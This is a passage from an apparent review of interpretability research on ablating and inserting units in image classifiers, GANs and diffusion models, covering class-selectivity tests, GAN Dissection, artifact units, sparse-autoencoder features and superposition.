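How much a class depends on one unit also varies with how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet, its accuracy stayed about the same, but the maximum class drops shrank in each layer. This fits the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization makes units less class-selective.

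Dropout had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained another version with half of the fifth layer's units off at each training step. It was 2% less accurate than the original, and its maximum class drops were much smaller in the fifth layer but larger in the fourth, which had no dropout. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation.

They conclude that dropout spreads class-specific information over many units. Spare copies of the kind that Morcos and colleagues described would also produce smaller drops in accuracy, but copying alone would not make the units harder to interpret. The fifth layer had far fewer interpretable units after training with dropout, so dropout must have changed how the network represents at least some of the information.

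### Twenty units for ski resorts

In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the class-by-class test on a deeper network, a VGG-16 trained on Places. They worked on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could tell a given class from all the others. Their test weights the class and everything else equally, so chance accuracy is 50%.

For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered this score on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate validation images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

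| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network scored 31.4 points above chance on ski resorts. Removing four units, fewer than 1% of the layer, eliminated over half of that margin, and removing 20 eliminated 89%. When only those 20 units remained, the network kept 88% of the margin, though it could hardly classify anything else. The 20 units were therefore nearly necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. Accuracy over all classes barely changed without them, so they were not simply the best units in the layer.

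Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered the average score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced scores by only 3.6 points on average. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units even improved the score.

Adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make a network give a wrong answer, provided further evidence. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the image contained no such things. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the false one. The network was intact during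 these attacks, so the units' importance can't be only a side effect of forcing them to zero.

The units that matter for ski resorts also matter for other classes. The top four units for each of 365 classes make 1,460 entries, shared among 512 units, so the average unit is in the top four for nearly three classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units in the top four for many classes also best matched a nameable concept, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

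This makes sense for scenes, since a tree detector is useful for forests, parks and gardens. The index of Morcos and colleagues could therefore give only middling scores to the units that best support the case for interpretable units.

### Objections to counting the worst-hit class

The maximum class drop is biased upward because it is the worst of hundreds of results. Suppose that ablating a unit changes some answers at random, regardless of class, so that 5% of images go from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay the same on average. But with 200 images per class, the change in each class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the worst of 365 classes would typically lose between 6 and 7 points. On ImageNet, where Zhou and colleagues had 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, the worst class would lose about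 14 points.

Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to explain this way. The bias matters more for the claim that over half of the units in a layer are important to some class, because that claim relies on many smaller drops. A drop of 10 points on Places would still be unlikely under these assumptions, but some classes may be fragile, losing more accuracy than others after almost any damage to the network. A large maximum drop therefore needs to be compared with the effect of removing something else.

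In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped units that had strong connections or similar activity, ablated each group, and measured the gap between the largest and smallest drops in class accuracy. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The average gap was smaller for the clustered groups than for the random ones in all 20 combinations of network and grouping method that they tested by ablation.

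So a wide spread in accuracy drops across classes is not enough to show that a group of units is specialized. But Hod and colleagues did not choose units for their selectivity, so this result does not count against the bed unit. As a baseline for single units, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer, which caused smaller maximum drops in class accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, also point out that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the class damaged by ablating a unit was not always the one for which the unit was most selective. Describing a unit by the class it is most selective for is misleading if the unit matters most to another class. This is less of a problem when the unit is described by a concept. A bed detector could respond most strongly to bedrooms but matter more for classifying youth hostels if bedrooms also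 contain other good clues.

Kanda and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting units, and performance on the preferred category typically got worse. The improvement on the other categories adds no further evidence. They had selected units whose deletion lowered the total loss, so if the preferred category got worse, the others had to improve overall. The changes were also tiny, so they support the direction of the effect but not its importance.

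Leavitt and Morcos also note that gains on other classes can cancel the damage. Some gains are expected because classes compete for the highest score. If a network without its bed unit stops mistaking hospital rooms for bedrooms, its accuracy on hospital rooms may rise. Yet Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the classes that gained and the removed unit. The gains were slight, and picking the most extreme of 365 results exaggerates gains as well as losses, so many of the gains may be noise.

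The 2020 study meets some of these objections. Bau and colleagues chose the important units on one set of images and measured the damage on another, so a unit that ranked high by luck would not keep its apparent effect. Zhou and colleagues describe no such separation for their greedy ablations, which may therefore look somewhat more damaging than they were. Bau and colleagues also averaged over every class instead of reporting the worst, and their two-way score rises when a network makes fewer false identifications of a class and falls when it misses more real ones.

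But their design doesn't test whether removing a unit harms its preferred class most. They chose units by how much damage removing them caused, then looked at what those units responded to. They did find that the units important to a class were mostly more active for that class, which gives the idea some support. A direct test would choose units by their responses alone, then measure the damage from removing them.

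### Removing units chosen for their responses

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran a test of this kind. They used an AlexNet trained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They used a separate set of pictures to identify units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. To measure recognition, they trained a classifier on the network's output to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among its top five answers 61.5% of the time on average.

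Prince and colleagues then set all the face-selective units to zero, across the layers, and repeated this for the other three groups. Without the face units, the ten worst-hit classes lost an average of 53.2 points of top-five accuracy. When they removed the scene units instead, the same classes gained 2.4 points. They used different images to find the ten classes and to measure their losses, which removes the bias from choosing the worst results.

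ImageNet has no class for faces, and the classes hurt most by removing the face units included dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units made the network worse at recognizing padlocks and book jackets, but also insects. The units' names are therefore only a rough guide to what the network uses them for.

How strongly each class had activated the units before their removal was a better predictor of the damage. Classes that had activated a group more strongly lost more accuracy, with a correlation that averaged 0.57 in magnitude across the four groups. The relationship almost disappeared when Prince and colleagues removed random groups of the same size. It remained nearly as strong when they removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, with a correlation of 0.54.

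This is compatible with the weak correlations that Morcos and colleagues found between selectivity and overall damage, because Prince and colleagues asked which classes the network would recognize less well without a given group of units. A unit's responses can be a good guide to which classes its removal will affect, even if they don't predict the total damage well.

Researchers have since found similar effects in models that combine vision and language. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) used pictures from neuroscience experiments to find units that responded selectively to written words. Ablating them impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact, while ablating random units had no such selective effect.

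In a related experiment on faces, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*) built Topo-Omni by adapting an existing model that processes video, sound and text. They arranged its units on a two-dimensional sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells often do in the brain. Units that preferred faces formed clusters.

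When the researchers suppressed the most selective 10% of the face units in the part of the model that processes images, its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it could still recognise most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for any of these other categories barely affected face identification. When the researchers instead pushed 15% of the face units towards their usual response to faces, the model detected a face in nearly every image, whatever the image showed. Doing the same with the body, scene and object units had much weaker effects.

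To suppress the units, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the difference between the units' average response to faces and their average response to everything else, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the units' activations. An ordinary ablation would have fixed the units at zero. A suppressed unit could still vary with the image, and its signal may have counted against a face, which could do more damage than silencing the unit. The units were also unusual because the training had deliberately gathered those with similar responses into clusters. The experiment shows that a small group of selective units can control whether this model detects a face, but it is weaker evidence about the units that form in an ordinary classifier.

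## Removing and adding objects in image generators

When experimenters ablate a unit in an image generator, they can see the effect in the picture, rather than having to infer the unit's contribution from changes in a classifier's scores. If the units that match trees help to produce trees, switching them off should leave fewer trees in the scene. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *GAN Dissection* (2018) and found that forcing about 20 units off or on could remove or add objects.

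### How a generator makes an image

Their generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other, as De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, explain. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, receives an image x, which may be real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

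V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. It adjusts the generator to lower V by making images that the discriminator scores as real. In theory, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, but in practice training is often unstable.

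Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, in which the generator and discriminator both gain layers during training. Each generator learned from unlabeled photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. The generator in their 2020 study takes 512 random numbers as input and has 15 convolutional layers. Most of the experiments were on the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each producing an 8-by-8 map of numbers. The finished image is 256 pixels wide, so each number in a map corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

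Units in a generator activate before the image exists, unlike those in a classifier, which respond to an existing image. Bau and colleagues give the example of unit 381 in a kitchen generator, which is active where lamp shades appear. The unit may help to cause the lamp shades, but it can't be detecting them, because it activates before they exist.

A close match between a unit's activation and the lamp shades in an image doesn't prove that the unit helps draw them. An earlier layer might determine that the scene will contain a lamp and activate several units in the fourth layer, only some of which affect the pixels. The others would match the lamp shades just as well. Telling them apart requires changing the units and seeing what happens to the image.

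### Matching units to objects

Generated images have no labels, so Bau and colleagues ran them through a segmentation network that can label 336 objects, 29 object parts and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units that specialise in part of an object.

The score for a unit and a concept is again the IoU, but *GAN Dissection* sets a separate activation threshold for every pair of unit and concept, at the level that maximises the information quality ratio:

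ratio = I(A; S) / H(A, S)

Here A indicates whether the unit's activation is above the threshold at a pixel, and S indicates whether the segmentation network marks the concept there. I is the mutual information between A and S, and H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose trees cover 20 of an image's 100 pixels. At a high threshold, the unit is active at 20 pixels, 15 of them on trees, and the ratio is about 0.25. At a lower threshold, it is active at 50 pixels, 19 of them on trees, but the ratio falls to about 0.11 because the other 31 are not on trees. The method would select the high threshold, which gives an IoU of 15/25, or 0.6. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of images.

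One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Often, many units matched the same object. In one layer of the dining room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of a living room generator, 65 matched sofas.

Units that match objects are most common in the middle layers of a generator, whereas in the scene classifiers they are most common near the end. In the living room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Many did in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards most units matched materials, edges and colours. This makes sense if the network determines what the scene contains before it determines how the scene looks.

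To check the labels, the researchers asked people to describe the images that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer of the living room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method also gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. Some of the units it missed matched things the segmentation network had no name for, such as the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures.

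### Forcing units off and on

The second stage of the method changes the units. Write r for the activations of one layer and f for all the layers after it, so that the image is f(r). Bau and colleagues made two altered versions of each image:

- To ablate a set of units U, they set the units' activations to zero at the chosen positions.
- To insert the set, they set its activations to a constant, k. Each unit has its own constant for each kind of object, equal to its average activation at places where that object appears.

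They then measured how much of the object the segmentation network found in each version. The average causal effect (ACE) of the set U on an object c is

ACE = E[s_c(inserted image)] − E[s_c(ablated image)]

where s_c is 1 at a pixel that shows the object and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over images and positions. If trees cover 40% of the tested area with the units forced on and 10% with them forced off, the effect is 0.3. A rare object such as a door can never reach a large value on this scale, so the researchers divided by the share of pixels that the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 20%, the normalised effect is 1.5.

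They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they had to search for sets. A layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to test. Their solution was to give every unit a dial, α, between 0 and 1, and to turn all the dials gradually. With the dials partly turned, the two interventions become

ablation: (1 − α) × r

insertion: α × k + (1 − α) × r

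A unit with α = 0.3 keeps 70% of its activation in the ablated version, and in the inserted version moves 30% of the way towards the constant. Because small changes to the dials now produce small changes in the image, ordinary gradient-based training can adjust them. It minimises

loss = −ACE + λ‖α‖₂

The second term penalises large dial settings, with a weight λ, so that a unit's dial stays high only if the unit contributes enough.

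The search starts with each unit's dial set in proportion to its IoU score, with the best-matching unit at 1. Most positions in a church scene are uninformative about doors, so the researchers selected training positions so that half contain the object and the other half don't but would if every unit were set to its constant. After training, they kept the 20 units with the highest dials and set the other dials to zero. They chose 20 to compare objects and generators on equal terms, not as an estimate of how many units an object needs.

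They compared these sets with the units that had the highest IoU for trees, and reported that ablating the units ranked highest by the optimised dials removed trees more effectively. How closely a unit matches an object is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether the unit helps cause the object to appear.

### Trees, windows and chairs

The best figure for trees comes from 2020, when Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU alone. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees from the fourth layer of a church generator. Across 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings looked the same, and the images remained about as realistic.

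Removing the tree units left a coherent scene, with walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed details of the building that the tree then hid. This is plausible, since the other 492 units in the layer were intact at those positions and could have carried information about the building. But the image alone doesn't show when the generator computed the wall. The later layers might have produced it only after the ablation, by extending the building around it.

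How easily other objects could be removed depended on the object and the kind of scene. In conference rooms, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for each of five kinds of object. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took a window's place.

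Their explanation is that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs almost always include it. Conference rooms can lack curtains but nearly always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. A simpler possibility is that more units produce the objects that are always present. The living room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, so ablating 20 of them would leave 45. Every test removed exactly 20 units, so the conference room results can't show whether an object is hard to remove because the generator must include it or because more units produce it.

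### Units that spoil the image

Some units matched no object but were most active in images with obvious flaws. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, from a sample of 1,000, that most activated each unit. Picking 20 of these artifact units from the 512 in the fourth layer took about ten minutes.

They measured the effect of removing these units with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features for generated and real images. A lower FID is better. They also asked people which of two versions of an image looked more realistic.

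| Version of the generator | FID | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random baseline rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units improves the score by making the images smoother or simpler. But the researchers calculated the FID on 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units, so the table doesn't show that all the generator's images would improve as much. In a summary of an invited talk, *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give different numbers for the same comparison: an FID of 52.87 before ablation, 32.11 after it and 52.27 with random units, with 79.0% of judgments in favour of the repaired images. They don't explain the difference, though the conclusion is the same.

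This is clearer evidence of harmful units than anything in the classifier experiments, because the improvement was large enough for people to see. But these units were all linked to flaws, so the result is not evidence against units that match trees or doors.

Harmful units were harder to find automatically. Bau and colleagues scored each unit by the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Only 10 of the 20 worst-scoring units were among the 20 that people had flagged.

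Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found units with poor scores on this measure whose images looked perfectly natural. They proposed a method closer to the matching of units to objects. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed, trained a classifier on them together with real photographs, and used a map of the regions that most influenced its decisions to estimate where each flaw lay. Each unit's score was its average IoU with the flawed regions. They compared the methods on 1,000 flawed images from each of three Progressive GANs, with these FID scores:

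| Change to the generator | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by overlap with flaws ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Overlapping units weakened across several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

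For faces, ablating the units chosen by the FID method harmed the images more than ablating random units did. Choosing units by their overlap with flaws in the images worked better in all three generators, but ablating the units chosen this way barely improved the faces.

Tousi and colleagues also found that several units usually contributed to one type of flaw. Neither automatic method put all the units for one texture error in its top 20, so the error remained, but removing 15 units the researchers picked by hand eliminated it. Removing more units shrank the flaw but also made the trees and buildings worse, so their final method weakens the worst 20% of units in each early layer instead of silencing a few completely.

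Even with this method, people judged only about half of the corrected images to be normal, and some faces lost their glasses along with the flaw. In later generators, the FID fell only from 117.91 to 113.08 for StyleGAN2 and from 145.15 to 143.85 for U-Net GAN, on just 100 images each. In the same year, *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) replaced the labels and the extra classifier with a measure based on the generator's own activations.

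### Where a door can go

Insertion tests whether activating a set of units is enough to produce an object. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the largest causal effect on doors in a generator of church images and activated them at a single position in the fourth layer. The intervention was identical each time, but the doors that appeared on buildings matched their surroundings in size, angle, material and style. Sometimes the intervention enlarged an existing door instead of adding a new one.

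In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether they could add a door at each position in 10,000 images by forcing 20 units, chosen by IoU, to a high activation. In most positions, no door appeared. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window, and almost impossible to add in trees or in the sky.

Bau and colleagues measured how much each unit's map changed, in proportion to its usual size, in the layers after the insertion. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. It was larger when the door units were forced on near a building than near trees or sky. The researchers describe the later layers as suppressing a door that doesn't suit its context, and say they don't know how this happens.

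So the door units alone are not enough to make a door. Their effect depends on what the other units in the layer represent at that position. An average causal effect combines positions where the door units work well with positions where they do nothing, so it can be small even if the effect is strong in the right context, as with the bed unit in the classifier.

### What the generator results leave open

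None of these experiments shows that a single unit is responsible for an object. The sets had 20 units, about 4% of the layer, and removing them still left nearly half of the tree pixels in place. Bau and colleagues also examined unit 314 in a kitchen generator, which matched parts of windows. They compared 800 images that had large windows with 800 that didn't, and the unit's peak activation predicted which kind an image was with 78.2% accuracy. Many images had large windows even though unit 314 was inactive, so other units can evidently make windows without it.

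The researchers optimised the set of units for its effect on trees, so an effect on trees is expected. The search does show that a small set can have this effect, even on images it was not tuned on. But it can't show that units which *match* trees are the ones that matter, because an optimised set could include units with no clear match. The 2020 tree experiment is better evidence for that claim, because its units were chosen only by their match, before the effect of removing them was measured.

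All these measurements rely on the segmentation network, whose average IoU for objects was only 23.4% on its own benchmark. Errors that are equally common before and after ablation would largely cancel out in a percentage drop, so the low IoU doesn't by itself cast doubt on the 53.3% drop. It would be more serious if ablation turned some trees into green smears that the network no longer recognised as trees. The optimised sets carry an extra risk because the search rewards any change that lowers the network's tree score, including one that only makes the network miss trees that are still there. The researchers' pictures show that some trees are really gone, but they don't show how much of the measured drop is real.

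Bau and colleagues saw the segmentation network mislabel distorted images from an older GAN, marking parts of bedrooms as sky, ground and buildings. They recommend leaving out units whose most activating images look unrealistic. Doing so removed the spurious labels, but only for flaws bad enough to affect the FID.

The tests measure how well tree units control trees, so they support the claim that many interpretable units do what their labels suggest. But they don't compare how much the whole image depends on tree units with how much it depends on units that have no clear meaning, so they leave open whether a generator needs interpretable units more than others.

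### From GANs to diffusion models

Later GANs offered finer control. In StyleGAN2, a separate set of numbers, called the style, scales each unit's output. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many style channels that each controlled a distinct visual attribute in one part of the image, with little effect on anything else. Each of these controls uses one channel, whereas *GAN Dissection* used sets of 20 units. But changing a channel's scale shows only that the channel can change an attribute, which might still appear with the channel switched off.

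Most text-to-image systems now use diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing some of the noise at each step, guided by a written prompt. A unit can therefore affect the image at many steps, and the effect of ablating it can depend on which step is chosen.

Researchers have ablated single units and groups of units in these models, with mixed results. *OrthoEraser* (2026) describes a method for finding and suppressing units linked to sensitive content. On a set of test prompts, suppressing these units reduced the number of images in which a detector found such content from 646 to 5. Amplifying them raised the number only to 691, so the units seem to be much closer to necessary than to sufficient. However, the original model may already have produced such content for most of the prompts that could yield it.

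*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports an opposite result for 140 units in one layer that were sensitive to visual illusions. Zeroing them had no more effect on the illusion in the output than zeroing 140 random units, and amplifying them up to threefold had no consistent effect. The overall change to the images was also tiny. On this evidence, the units track the illusions but don't produce them. Intervention is needed because units can track something without producing it.

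A third study, *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026), ranked the units in five diffusion models by the size of their average activation. Zeroing a few of the largest at every layer and step caused image quality to collapse, while zeroing the same number of the smallest had little effect. In one model, the maps of the 12 largest units overlapped the main subject, whatever it was, by about 0.5 on average at the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest. These units are important and carry information about the scene, but they aren't selective for any particular object.

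The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of these units. A unit with a very large average activation may never come near zero in normal use, so zeroing it gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, while zeroing a unit that is already near zero changes almost nothing. Earlier work that Turri and colleagues cite found that disturbing such units mostly harmed fine detail and left the overall content intact. Turri and colleagues' strongest reply is a transfer experiment, in which copying the units' activations from one image into the generation of another moved the result towards the first image's prompt. An unspecific disturbance would not do this.

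### Removing features instead of units

Much of the recent work has moved from single units to learned combinations of units. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a single unit may encode several concepts, so removing one concept damages others. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a weighted combination of units, which makes it a single direction as Morcos and colleagues use the term.

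Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, including David Bau, compared features with units directly in *One-Step is Enough* (2024). They describe their interventions as similar to those of *GAN Dissection* but on features. They trained autoencoders with 5,120 features on each of four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model. They then generated two images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. While regenerating the bunny image, they subtracted some of the bunny's features and added some of the pig's.

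For the same amount of change to the picture, features brought it closer to the new prompt than units did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which GAN units had done well. A common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. Simply copying the whole pattern of activations in the region was also highly effective, so part of the features' success comes from the information in the layer rather than from how the dictionary divides it up.

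In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) came closest to repeating the original method. They labelled features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their overlap with objects in the generated images, requiring an IoU above 0.5. They then turned up the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the image and turned them down everywhere else.

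Intervening early in the generation process moved the object to the chosen quarter of the image. Intervening halfway through no longer did. In one case, turning up the book features changed a teacup into a book but left the original book where it was. Interventions near the end changed only small details. Even the early interventions had to be strong, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute partly to shortcuts that carry information around the altered block. An ablation in such a model might therefore fail only because it came too late or because the information took another route.

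In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found the same dependence on timing in FLUX.1 schnell, a newer model that makes an image in four steps. Suppressing a group of cat features in the part of the network that processes the prompt removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. In a separate test on 36 images, suppressing cat features at all four steps removed the cat from 88.9% of them.

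These figures are not comparable with the 53.3% for trees. The researchers counted whole objects and used human judges who didn't know which images had been altered, which avoids the problems of measuring with a segmentation network. But in the 36-image test they multiplied the features' activations by −60, whereas ablation multiplies them by zero. Multiplying by −60 is a far stronger intervention, because it pushes the network away from cats as well as removing the signal for them.

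Mazur and colleagues also traced which earlier features contributed to a given feature, which revealed some that a search for matching activity would have missed. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", one set of five features was active on the words for the bat. Another five were active on related words such as "batter" and "glove", but not on "baseball bat". The researchers suppressed each set in 48 images made from 16 prompts.

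Suppressing the features for the baseball bat itself replaced or removed it in 45.8% of the images. Suppressing the related features did so in only 6.3%. In 87.5%, it left an object of the right shape that was no longer recognisable as a bat, such as a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable object in 2.1%. Much of what made the object a baseball bat therefore came from features that were not active on its name.

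## The case that concepts are spread over many units

The first two cases are both about single units, and they differ on which units matter and for what. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a single unit, selective or not, is often the wrong thing to study because networks usually encode a concept in a combination of units.

Fong and Vedaldi argue that if a layer represents more concepts than it has units, some concepts must share units. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units, but a network may need to represent far more than 256 things to make sense of photographs. The Broden image set alone has labels for 1,197 concepts. These numbers don't show how much sharing there is, so Fong and Vedaldi set out to measure it.

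### One unit against a weighted combination

Their method, Net2Vec, gives each concept a list of weights, one for every unit in a layer. Fong and Vedaldi ran Broden's images through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, the same threshold as in *Network Dissection*. At each position in an image, the method adds up the weights of the units that are above their thresholds:

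score = w₁ × on₁ + w₂ × on₂ + … + w₂₅₆ × on₂₅₆

Here onₖ is 1 if unit k is above its threshold and 0 if it isn't. The method marks the position as showing the concept if the score is positive.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 3 for a unit that responds to muzzles, 1 for a unit that responds to fur and −2 for a unit that responds to cats' ears. A position with a muzzle and fur scores 4, so the method marks it as dog. A position with fur and cats' ears scores −1, so the method doesn't mark it. In a combination, one unit can therefore count against a concept that another unit supports.

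Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one part of Broden and measured the IoU on another. For comparison, they took the single unit with the highest IoU on the first part and measured its IoU on the second. Only the held-out images can show a real advantage for combinations, because a single unit is itself a combination with one weight of 1 and the rest zero, so a well-fitted combination should never do worse on the images used for fitting.

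Fong and Vedaldi compared combinations of units with the best single unit on two tasks. The first used the 682 concepts with pixel labels. In the second, which covered 1,189 concepts, they used each unit's average activation to decide whether an image contained the concept. Combinations did better on average in every layer and on both tasks. They improved on the best single unit by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels. Fong and Vedaldi interpret the larger improvement as a sign that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units.

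The combination did not outperform the best single unit for every concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which it did at least as well.

| AlexNet layer | Marking where the concept is | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

In the fifth layer, the best single unit was therefore better at marking nearly a quarter of the concepts. Fong and Vedaldi put the exceptions at around 10%, which is roughly right for the second task but too low for this one. They found that most exceptions had few training images, often between 10 and 100, or were objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. Fitting 256 weights to 20 images is likely to pick up accidents of those images, and choosing one unit carries much less of that risk. The exceptions may therefore be due to poor fitting rather than to a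 single unit encoding the concept completely, but the test can't separate these explanations.

The best single unit also missed many instances of its concept. On many pictures of dogs or trains, its IoU was zero, often because the unit never rose above its threshold. This doesn't show in the usual score, which pools the pixels of all the images. Researchers who look only at the pictures that most activate a unit will miss it too, since the unit works best on those. When Fong and Vedaldi sampled pictures of dogs and airplanes from across the range of scores, the combination of units produced sensible outlines for most of them, but the single unit did so only for those with higher scores.

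### How many units a concept needs

To count the units needed to recognise a concept, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the fifth layer's units by the size of their weights, kept only the top-ranked ones and fitted new weights for those alone. In detecting whether a concept was present, performance levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other kinds of concept. In locating a concept, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

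These counts are rough. For materials and parts, performance dropped when the researchers added more units. They blame unstable training, so the figure of 8 may reflect how hard the weights were to fit. The ranking can also overcount, because two units that carry the same information may both receive a large weight when either would be enough.

More importantly, the counts show how many units help an outside observer read a concept from the layer. Fong and Vedaldi did not ablate any units, so the classifier may use fewer units or different ones. The ski resort experiment did test which units the network uses, and the network also relied on a small group there, 20 of 512 units.

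Single-unit scores are still informative on this view. For about 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, units with higher IoU scores also tended to have larger positive weights, and the correlation was statistically significant. A unit that *Network Dissection* labels as a dog detector is therefore usually one of the main contributors to "dog", though other units also contribute.

### How often concepts share a unit

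Fong and Vedaldi also recorded which single unit was best for each concept. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were best for at least 20 concepts when marking a concept's position, and for at least 30 when deciding whether a concept was present. In most layers, a substantial share of the units were not the best for any concept.

Some concepts had to share a best unit, because every concept has one, even if that unit performs poorly. With 682 concepts and 256 units in the fifth layer, the average unit is best for 2.7 concepts, however the network works. The uneven distribution is more informative than the sharing itself, since a few units are best for very many concepts.

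The fitted weights also show how concepts share units. Each concept's list of weights is a direction in the layer's space, and two concepts with similar lists depend on similar units. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" at 0.81 and "horse" at 0.73. With weights from the second task, the closest were "muzzle" at 0.73 and "paw" at 0.65.

A shared unit can still have a single meaning. Unit 66 in the fifth layer helped to mark sheep, horses and cows, and it seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal. Such a unit is easy to describe, and removing it would probably affect recognition of all three animals. Polysemantic units are harder to account for because they respond to things that have nothing obvious in common.

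### Three features in two units

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as a texture or an object.

Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, and has to represent whales, lamps and tractors. A whale activates only the first unit, a lamp only the second, and a tractor both. The next layer then computes three scores, replacing negative results with zero:

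whale = u₁ − u₂

lamp = u₂ − u₁

tractor = u₁ + u₂ − 1

| Image | u₁ | u₂ | Whale score | Lamp score | Tractor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tractor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

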